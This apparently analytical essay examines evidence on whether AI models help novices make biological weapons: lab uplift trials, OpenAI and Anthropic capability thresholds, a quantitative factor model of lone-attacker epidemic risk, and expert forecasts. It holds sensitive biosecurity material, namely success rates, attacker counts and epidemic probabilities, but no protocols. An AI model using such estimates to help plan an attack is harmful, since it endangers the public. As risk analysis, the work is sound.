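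This does not prove uplift either. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, and there is about a 15% probability that models make no difference or hinder users. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that results on one task are some evidence of the effect on the others. Overall, the trial suggests that modest help is more likely than not, and that more than about a 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task is unlikely for these models and these users. *BioTIER* (2026), a separate paper about when models should refuse requests, similarly reports that the trial found no significant overall effect, that its statistical power was reduced because so many people failed, and that some uplift is possible.

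Even a clear result would have supported only a limited capability judgment. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. On the other hand, few participants were skilled at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case, since users with better tools or more practice could get more help from a model.

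### Trials and newer models

Whether the result would hold for models released since depends partly on why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, which text conveys poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, a model with better knowledge might not help much more.

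Bad advice is another explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations with the models. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on similar problems. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, also told reporters that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

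These findings are a good reason to expect more uplift from current models than the trial found. They do not show how much more, because accurate advice helps only if a novice can act on it. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares Hong's and Zhang's trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is plausible, but the two trials used different people and tasks, and a ratio of accuracy on questions cannot be compared directly with a ratio of laboratory successes.

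### Developers' thresholds

Developers must decide which safeguards to use before they release a model, so they cannot wait for complete evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. They wrote these thresholds for their own decisions, though governments can also use such thresholds to trigger policies.

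| Threshold | Who would get help | Help with what | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice | Creating severe biological harm | Treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making and using a known weapon with catastrophic potential | Treated Mythos 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as having this capability |
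| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a novel weapon without the rare specialists it would otherwise need | Judged that Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 fall short |

None of these definitions takes into account how many people want a biological weapon or how likely they are to try to get one, so a model could cross a threshold even if there were no would-be attackers.

### What "cannot rule out" means

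When developers write that they "cannot rule out" a capability, they mean that their evidence does not exclude it. How much evidence would exclude it depends on their standard. Suppose a developer rules out a capability only when it is at least 95% sure that the model lacks it. The developer must then write "cannot rule out" whether it thinks the chance that the model has the capability is 6% or 90%, and readers cannot tell from the phrase which estimate it holds. Either figure would be the probability that the model has the capability, not the probability of an attack.

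The choice of words also depends on the burden of proof. RAND required evidence that models helped, did not find it, and reported no measurable change. A developer that required evidence of safety could have looked at the same 15 groups and reported that it could not rule out substantial help. Both statements would have been accurate. Poor evidence makes it easier to say that substantial help cannot be ruled out, and a developer that had run no tests could say so truthfully.

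A model that fails basic virology questions probably cannot guide a novice through difficult work, although OpenAI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. As models improve and pass these questions, developers lose this evidence that a model cannot help, but a passing score does not show that it can guide a novice. Developers could therefore report in 2025 that they could "no longer" rule out serious help, even though they had not shown that any novice had received it.

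OpenAI's July 2025 decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, shows the reasoning clearly. OpenAI treated it as High while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It argued that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that a series of improvements could push a model past it, even if each one looked minor. This is a good reason not to compare each new model only with the one before.

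The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions, and AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted that it performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. SecureBio found a clearer improvement on questions that required searching many papers. It chose ten such questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. The experts saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience, but thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. They also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

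Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but believed that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI again acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence when it treated GPT-5 as High. Other organisations' summaries can make the judgment sound firmer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, supported the decision, and its *Risky Business* attributes it to OpenAI's belief that there is "a risk" of meaningful help to novices. That is a fair account of OpenAI's motive, but it does not mention that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence.

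### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* (2025) states that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of the company's threshold, and so applied the corresponding safeguards. By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models, including Opus 5 in July and later Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

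Treating a model as capable is a decision about safeguards, but it can sound like a finding. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the same judgment in three ways. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the main text, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The two later statements fit the evidence better, but the executive summary is the part most people will read.

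The evidence for CB-1 includes two long virology design exercises, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the VCT, its threshold for a notable score is the expert average of 22%, which leading models passed long ago. Anthropic plans to retire another scored exercise, on DNA design, because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work biologically.

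Anthropic's judgment about CB-2 depends more on expert opinion. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model can save a skilled team a lot of time without replacing the rare specialist the team needs. But Anthropic called its conclusion about the threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models.

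The definition of the threshold had also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but it affects comparisons between judgments over time, since significant help to a team might have met the old wording and would not by itself meet the new one.

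Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating in biology was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. In chemistry, two experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely, the result depends heavily on which experts the company asks.

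Anthropic ran another exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with PhDs had 16 hours and help from people skilled in using AI. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams with general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell the two apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can make up for much of a gap in expertise, at least in planning and for people who already have a PhD. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, because it rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

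### Knowledge, laboratory success and precaution

Critics object that most of this evidence measures knowledge, while a weapon requires laboratory success. The trial by Hong and colleagues strongly supports this objection. They chose models that scored well on biology tests, yet about 95% of the people who used them failed the core sequence. They suggest that such tests may overestimate how much models help novices, because experts write the questions in technical language and a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly says in the Hindustan Times article that producing a working virus is harder than following a recipe.

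The main reply is that testing is slower than the release of new models. Hong and colleagues finished eight weeks of laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the laboratory work ended. Between late May and early September 2026, Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial of each model before adding special safeguards would either delay every release by months or release models without those safeguards in the meantime. If a mistake could contribute to mass deaths, it is reasonable to add safeguards first and test more thoroughly later.

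This argument is strong when the safeguards cause little inconvenience. Anthropic's safeguards do cause some, because they restrict access to some biology capabilities that legitimate researchers also want, and those researchers must apply for an exemption. Anthropic believes its safeguards make catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities "low, but still not negligible", but the system card does not attach a probability to "low". How much inconvenience to researchers is worthwhile depends partly on how likely an attack would be without the safeguards.

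## How a capability judgment becomes an attack probability

A laboratory trial cannot show by itself how likely an attack is. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, estimated the factors a trial doesn't measure for one threat model and published the numbers, so readers can work out how much a trial would contribute to the probability estimate.

Righetti imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps such people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). If these rates stayed constant for a decade, the probability of at least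 one such epidemic in that time would rise from about 1.5% to 10%.

This conditional forecast leaves open whether any AI system will pass the tests. Still, few people have made even a forecast of this kind. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls current attempts to quantify AI risk "nascent and diverse". One proposal in its survey multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Righetti uses the same kind of calculation with more steps.

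### One threat model and six factors

In this threat model, a lone attacker is one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The attacker makes a virus and releases it deliberately. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" here), and others. He estimates six factors.

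| Factor | What it measures | PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People with the education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| L | Share who could make a virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| O | Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| R | People who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Low |
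| E | Probability that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| D | Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The yearly probability of an epidemic, P, comes from multiplying the first five factors for each group and adding the results:

P ≈ Σ (A × L × O × R × E)

Expected deaths per year ≈ P × D

Strictly, the first formula gives the average number of epidemics a year. When that number is far below one, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one epidemic that year.

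Without any help from AI, 1% of the 20 million science graduates, or 200,000, could make a virus. About 26% of those, or 52,000, could also handle the rest of the project. If 0.03 in every million try each year, there will be about 0.0016 capable attackers a year, or one every 640 years. One in five of their attacks would cause an epidemic, so this group contributes about 0.03% to the yearly chance of one.

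Each share applies only to people who have passed the earlier steps. Someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably more able or more determined than the average graduate, and so more likely to complete the remaining steps. Righetti therefore set his estimate of operational success higher than he would have for graduates in general. An analyst who multiplied average success rates instead would make the whole project look harder than it is.

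Multiplication can also mislead when a stage can be completed in more than one way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a shorter formula, which multiplies the number of attempts a year by the probability of completing every stage and by the harm. It warns that assigning such a stage a single small probability understates the chance of success. If two independent routes each work 20% of the time, someone who can try both succeeds 36% of the time. Righetti partly avoids this problem because his operational factor covers success by any means, but he counts only attackers who make the virus themselves.

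### Evidence for the factors

The number of people is the best-supported factor. Righetti started from US data on degrees and wealth and scaled them up to the world. His range for science graduates is 10 million to 40 million, which is narrow for this model.

Laboratory success is much less certain. Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well novices do this kind of work. The only explicit estimate he found was by Rose and colleagues, whose 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. A larger survey of experts and forecasters implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs. Righetti also used error rates from surgery and other technical work to calculate how often someone would complete a long procedure. He got about 13% for PhDs and 0.02% for science graduates, the latter a fiftieth of the 1% he adopted.

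Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that, of would-be attackers who try for a month, about 32% would continue to three months, 16% to six and 8% to a year. In the larger survey, about 85% of the successes predicted for science graduates came from people who tried for at least six months. To raise the overall rate much, AI would have to help novices succeed before most of them gave up.

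The trial by Hong and colleagues, published after Righetti's report, provides some direct evidence. Its success rates were 5% to 7%, but the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, so these rates do not show that Righetti's 1% is too low. The researchers did not find the 10-point gain he imagines, though they could not quite rule one out. At the top of the trial's confidence interval, AI would have raised success from 6.6% to about 17%.

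Righetti had to rely on loose comparisons to estimate the chance of operational success, which covers obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. One database records 581 attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. He also looked at 23 elaborate heists, 18 of them successful, and at 32 plots to assassinate a US president, two of which injured the target. These comparisons help rule out extreme estimates, but heists are poor evidence about biological attacks.

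The estimate for escalation to an epidemic rests on some of the weakest evidence. Righetti puts a 40% chance on some known virus being suitable, 50% on the attacker choosing it, and 80% on the outbreak then spreading despite countermeasures. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up to about 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out details that might help an attacker, so readers cannot check the estimate. Survey respondents also split into two camps on whether a suitable virus exists, so few of them may hold a middle view such as 40%.

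Righetti based the death toll on natural epidemics. They have a long record, but the average toll depends heavily on a few enormous events.

### How much of the increase comes from the trial

The next table gives yearly probabilities of an epidemic, recalculated by multiplying Righetti's central values and introducing his assumptions about AI one at a time. Righetti does not report these results himself.

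| Assumptions | PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.12% | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success also rises from 20% to 40%, and others' from 0.1% to 1% | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.10% | 0.69% |
| Twice as many science graduates and others also try | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.1% |

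The imagined trial would measure only the change in the second row, which accounts for about a third of the full increase. The rest depends on two assumptions that the trial would not test. Righetti assumes that an AI system able to help science graduates this much would also help the other groups, and that more people would try if they knew they were more likely to succeed. Both assumptions are reasonable, but he had no measurements for estimating the size of either effect.

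Because the factors multiply, the effect of each assumption depends on the others. At the baseline, doubling the number of science graduates and others who try would add 0.04 percentage points, because few of them could succeed. In the last row it would add 0.45 points, because with AI's help about ten times as many of them could succeed. Righetti finds the same pattern in expected deaths. Raising only science graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of trying to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises them above 100,000.

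Even the 0.47% may be too high, because Righetti adds the trial's 10 percentage points to the success rate of all science graduates who would attempt an attack. The trial would last three months, and Righetti estimates that only about 32% of would-be attackers who put in a month would continue that long. If only those people gained the 10 points, science graduates' success rate would rise to about 4% and the total to about 0.26%. That could be too low, since people who persisted for longer might gain more.

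The second test, on attack plans, has no separate effect on the numbers, because the estimate for operational success is the same before and after. Righetti explains that AI would improve people's plans but would also bring less able people through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to fail later. He says these two effects roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the offset, and a finding about better plans changes the probability only through it.

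In the recalculation, PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk at the baseline, although they are less than 0.1% of the people in the model. In the last row, they account for about a fifth. AI therefore raises the probability of an attack mainly by making many more novices capable of one, so the result depends on how many novices would ever want to carry one out.

### How often people try

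Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and simpler methods can get it. An infectious disease would also kill people on the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person.

But the lack of past attempts may be partly due to the difficulty of making one. Some of the experts cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out chemical attacks in the 1990s, as a group that might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been more accessible. If people have not tried because they expected to fail, better tools could lead more people to try, though the size of that increase cannot be estimated from a count of past attempts.

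There is little numerical evidence. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those whose education is known had a degree. Rose Hadshar's review of cases found about two science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic virus if they could. Righetti also compared the rate with those of mass shootings, serial killings and suicides by airline pilots, all of which he thinks are at least ten times as common. He separately estimated how many people hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic and how many of them would act. Across all his methods, including the most extreme survey answers, the figures for science graduates range from 0.00002 to 100 per million a year.

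The model has 20 million science graduates, so his chosen figure of 0.03 per million implies that about 0.6 of them a year spend at least a month trying to make such a virus. The figure for other people implies two more a year. Over 30 years, science graduates would make about 18 attempts, compared with the two or so in the public record.

Attempts that nobody detected or reported could explain some of this gap. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin, which has been involved in about eight public incidents in the United States this century, though some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The same could be true of viruses. If so, most of the attempts that the model assumes are missing from the public record, and people without access to intelligence files cannot check them.

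Righetti concludes in the appendix that only about one person in a billion would seriously pursue epidemic terrorism in a given year. That is about a thirtieth of 0.03 per million (one in 33 million) and below the bottom of the main text's range. A slip in the comparison with assassination plots may explain part of the difference. The main text gives their rate as "32 per 400M people-years", while the appendix gives one per 400 million. Thirty-two plots among about 175 million adults over roughly 80 years is about one per 440 million person-years, so the appendix rate is right and the main text's is more than thirty times too high.

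If science graduates and others try at the appendix's rate and PhDs at the rate in the main text, the baseline becomes 0.12% a year. The 10-point gain from the trial then raises it only to 0.13%, whereas under the published rates the same gain would triple the baseline. The same trial result could therefore mean a large increase in the probability of an epidemic or almost none, depending on how often people try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

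The estimate would have other problems even if everyone agreed on the historical rate. Terrorism comes in waves, so the past few decades may be a poor guide to the next. In the West, jihadist attacks rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Intent and ability may also be correlated. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. Righetti therefore assumes that PhDs attempt attacks at ten times the rate of science graduates, but he does not model the correlation within each group.

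### Reading the published tables

The label on the operational row in the main results tables could mislead anyone who reuses these numbers. It describes the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the figures are for the share who succeed. An earlier table in the same report makes this clear, since it shows about 22,000 of the 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus also succeeding operationally. Taking the label literally would give a baseline of about 0.18%, close enough to the published figure that the mistake would be easy to miss. In the AI scenario, it would give about 2.7% instead of 1.1%.

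The summary table also lists operational success for science graduates and others as 33%, while the later tables use 26% and one sentence in the text gives 50% for science graduates. With central values, 33% for both groups would give about 1.4% a year in the AI scenario, and 50% would give about 2.0%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about intent, but they could confuse someone trying to reproduce the results.

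The published results also differ from simple products because they come from a simulation. Righetti drew a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each range is lopsided, with a long tail of high values, so the simulation's middle result can differ from what you get by multiplying and adding the central values. For example, the table's central values give about 124,000 people able to carry out an attack at the baseline, while the published figure is 89,000.

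The difference is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the published figure is about 2,000. In the AI scenario, the product is about 26,000 and the published figure is 14,000. Righetti calls the published figures expected deaths, but they are medians, the midpoints of the simulated results. The averages would be higher because a few results are very high. If the simulated results follow a lognormal curve, a common lopsided distribution, the published baseline range implies an average of about 8,000.

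The same applies to the probability of an epidemic. Someone who thinks the yearly figure could be anything from 0.02% to 1.4% should use the average of the possibilities as their overall probability. Under the same assumption about the curve, that average is about 0.35%, more than twice the published 0.15%.

The abstract on GovAI's website still gives an older set of Righetti's results. It puts the increase at 0.1% to 0.6% a year, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damages. The full report gives 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion in damages.

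### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate forecasting, reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti paid them and asked them to spend about five hours on it. They gave ranges for each factor, saw the model's estimate from those ranges, and then gave their own final estimate, which could differ. Afterwards they could read a summary of one another's reasoning and revise their answers.

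Their median estimate of the yearly probability rose from 0.1% at the baseline (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% in the AI scenario (0.1% to 3.3%). This happens to match the old figures in the web abstract, so readers could easily confuse the two. Among the six experts alone, the median rose threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, compared with Righetti's sevenfold increase. The experts also thought AI would raise the number of capable people to about 350,000, roughly a third of his figure of 981,000.

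This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they made their estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study that used expert reviewers in a similar way, warns that showing people a finished model may pull their estimates towards it. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between this risk and letting reviewers criticise the reasoning. He had chosen experts with different published views, and their individual answers differed so widely that, for some factors, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

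The ranges were also wider for questions further from things people can count. The top of the typical range was about 10 times the bottom for the number of potential attackers, 100 times for the probability of an epidemic, and 1,000 times for expected deaths.

Multiplying uncertain numbers widens the range of the result. If two independent factors each have a tenfold range, their product has a range of about 26-fold. If the same mistake affects both, the range can approach a hundredfold. A more detailed model does not avoid this, because each new step adds its own uncertainty. But it shows which estimates people disagree about, while a single overall guess would hide those disagreements.

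### The whole chain and tacit knowledge

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that researchers were focusing too much on the information models can provide. They called for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would also cover materials, specialist skills, facilities and the later stages of an attack. They found no empirical study connecting access to information through a language model with the rest of the chain. Even if models made information easier to get, they wrote, the other steps might keep the likelihood of an attack low.

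Righetti's model partly meets this call by putting a number on each step. It also helps show that, when a later barrier stops all attackers equally, the whole-chain argument can establish a lower probability of an epidemic but not a smaller relative effect from AI. If operational success were half as high for everyone, the recalculated totals would fall from 0.16% and 1.1% to about 0.08% and 0.57%, still a sevenfold increase.

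A barrier that mainly stops novices has a different effect. If science graduates and others were only a tenth as likely to succeed operationally as Righetti assumes, the total would rise from about 0.12% to 0.33%, less than a threefold increase. The whole-chain argument is therefore most reassuring if the remaining barriers are hardest for the people AI helps most. That could well be true of novices without a well-equipped laboratory or a legitimate reason to order materials, but someone would have to measure it.

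Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. Their newest evidence concerned OpenAI's o1, so this conclusion predates the studies that found substantial uplift. It also relied partly on small studies such as RAND's. But their argument about the other steps does not depend on those small studies, and it also applies to newer models.

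The best-known reason to think novices will keep failing is that the work requires tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues cite biosecurity scholars who think people commonly overlook its importance, and scientists from the Soviet weapons programme who described how complicated it was to produce a new strain. Some specialists Righetti interviewed said new students need months to carry out this kind of work, even with supervision. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents despite spending about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction.

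On the other side, Righetti reports that many of the standard case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have since become simpler and training easier to find. People also vary widely in talent, so an average novice's failure is weak evidence about what the most able novices can do. A few exceptional people matter in a model that multiplies 1% by 20 million to get 200,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that laboratory automation and better design tools may turn some physical barriers into information problems, which AI can help with more easily.

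Tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt that an AI system will soon pass Righetti's first test. It is a weaker objection to what he concludes if a system passes, because a 10-point gain in a real laboratory would show that AI had overcome much of the problem, at least for some people. Tacit knowledge would then matter mainly because a novice attempting a real attack would have to set up a laboratory and solve problems without the trial's equipment and simplified tasks.

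### States and larger groups

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to change their chances. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) gives a related reason, that language models could make existing capabilities accessible to more people. Righetti's estimate excludes states, terrorist groups of more than five people, and weapons such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. He suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities.

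Righetti's 1.0% is a lower bound in the sense that it counts only lone attackers, and adding other attackers can only increase the total. But the estimate for lone attackers could itself be too high, and it would be much smaller with the lower figure for intent, so the true total could be below 1.0%.

Some AI tools may also matter most to the actors that a model of lone attackers leaves out. Peppin and colleagues thought that the risks from specialised biological tools were mainly limited to states and sophisticated users, because the tools require expertise and resources. Such a model also does not reflect Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors.

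Including states would take more than adding a row to the table. A rate of attempts per million people makes some sense for individuals, but there are fewer than 200 governments, and their decisions depend on rivalry, deterrence and fear of retaliation. A government may also build a weapon and never use it, so an analyst would have to estimate separately the chances that it starts a programme, succeeds and orders an attack.

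## What experts forecast when the capability is assumed

Righetti built his estimate from separate factors for one kind of attacker. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters directly for the yearly probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The question covered states, terrorist groups and individuals together. The researchers then asked how the answer would change in thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had achieved some test result by early 2026.

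### The forecasts

*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting blog's analysis of what AI systems can do in biology, reports medians for both groups. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%.

| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans and helps non-experts obtain materials | 2.3% | 3% |

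The Forecasting Research Institute describes the two groups' results as similar in its summary of the study. They are similar in the last row, where both medians are nearly eight times the starting figure. But on the virology test, the experts' median rises fivefold and the superforecasters' less than twofold. The superforecasters may have been less willing to treat a test score as a sign of practical ability, since they responded as strongly as the experts when the scenario had non-experts making a virus.

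The experts' median forecast was 1.5% if AI matched a top team on a test, but only 1.25% if it enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This is puzzling, because the second ability is much closer to a weapon and ought to get the higher figure. Perhaps some experts assumed that an AI system this good at the test would have many other dangerous abilities. The difference could also be noise, since a few changed answers can move the median of 46 people. The 1.5% is therefore a rough figure, and small differences between scenarios probably mean little.

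Williams and colleagues also asked about countermeasures. The experts' forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the increase. The institute's fuller description of the scenario also requires leading models to be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot download a model and remove its protections. This is a demanding assumption, since open models can probably already help experts to acquire and use known biological weapons, according to *AI and Biological Risk*.

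The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which readers could mistake for the range of opinion. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the median, and it would shrink if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much. A later survey by the institute, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, shows the disagreement better. Its median was also 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold effect that the experts in the first survey attributed to AI.

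Williams and colleagues recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. They invited about 1,500 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which was expected to take 5 to 15 hours. Of those who did, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But people who give that much time to a survey on AI and epidemics may be more worried about the subject than their colleagues.

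Their figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's. He counts only epidemics that are caused by lone attackers and kill at least 10,000 people. The survey's event requires ten times as many deaths, or $1 trillion in damage according to *AI and Biological Risk*, but it can have any human cause. In the later survey, "human-caused" included accidents such as a laboratory leak. If the experts in the first survey understood the phrase the same way, part of their 0.3% covers accidents rather than attacks. If accidents account for 0.1 percentage points and AI does not affect them, the probability of an attack would have to rise sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%, to bring the total to 1.5%.

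The survey and Righetti's model also do not independently support each other. Righetti co-authored the survey, used forecasting survey data in his model, and had the institute's help in surveying his reviewers.

### After a model passed the test

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, as TIME reported that July. By April 2025, according to the institute, OpenAI's o3 could match the best of five teams of virologists on the test, which is harder than outperforming most individual experts. The median respondent had not expected any model to do this until after 2030. The institute thinks models have probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

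The experts' 1.5% forecast is for 2028, so it does not give their probability for 2025 or 2026. It would be their current probability for 2028 only if they had learned nothing else relevant since, and they have learned a good deal more.

Respondents now know something about how AI came to pass the test. In early 2025, a respondent who expected AI to pass after 2030 had to imagine why it might pass by early 2026. AI might be advancing much faster than expected at everything, including practical guidance, or the test might be easier for AI than it looked. Suppose a forecaster thought these explanations equally likely, and put the probability of an epidemic at 2.5% under the first and 0.5% under the second. The conditional forecast would be the average, 1.5%. If later evidence made the forecaster 80% sure of the second explanation, the forecast would fall to 0.9%, even though the condition had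 come true exactly as stated.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which most novices failed despite using high-scoring models, is evidence of this kind. Anyone who gave 1.5% because they thought a high score meant a model could coach a novice through laboratory work should now give a lower figure. The trial is less relevant to someone who worried mainly about trained biologists, whom it did not test.

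Safeguards could also move the figure in either direction. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their protections in 2025, so anyone who had assumed they would not has a reason to go below 1.5%. But TIME reported in July 2025 that the law did not require DNA synthesis companies to screen what they sell. A respondent who had expected such a requirement by 2028, and no longer does, should go higher. The survey's 0.4% doesn't describe the present either, because it assumes that all the countermeasures are in place.

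### Whether 0.3% and 1.5% fit together

These doubts do not justify simply going back to 0.3%, because that figure also depended on whether AI would pass the test. Let *E* be the epidemic and *C* the condition that AI matches the top team by early 2026. The law of total probability states that

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given that AI reaches the standard, P(C) × 1.5% cannot exceed 0.3%. P(C), the probability that AI reaches the standard, can therefore be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. It can be that high only if there is no risk when AI falls short of the standard. If the forecaster puts the risk in that case at 0.2%, which is more realistic, P(C) is about 8%.

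This fits the respondents' expectation that AI would not reach the standard until after 2030. The 0.3% forecast included a small chance that AI would have this ability, so it is not quite a baseline risk. For the forecaster in the example, the true baseline is 0.2%, and the capability multiplies the risk by 7.5 rather than five.

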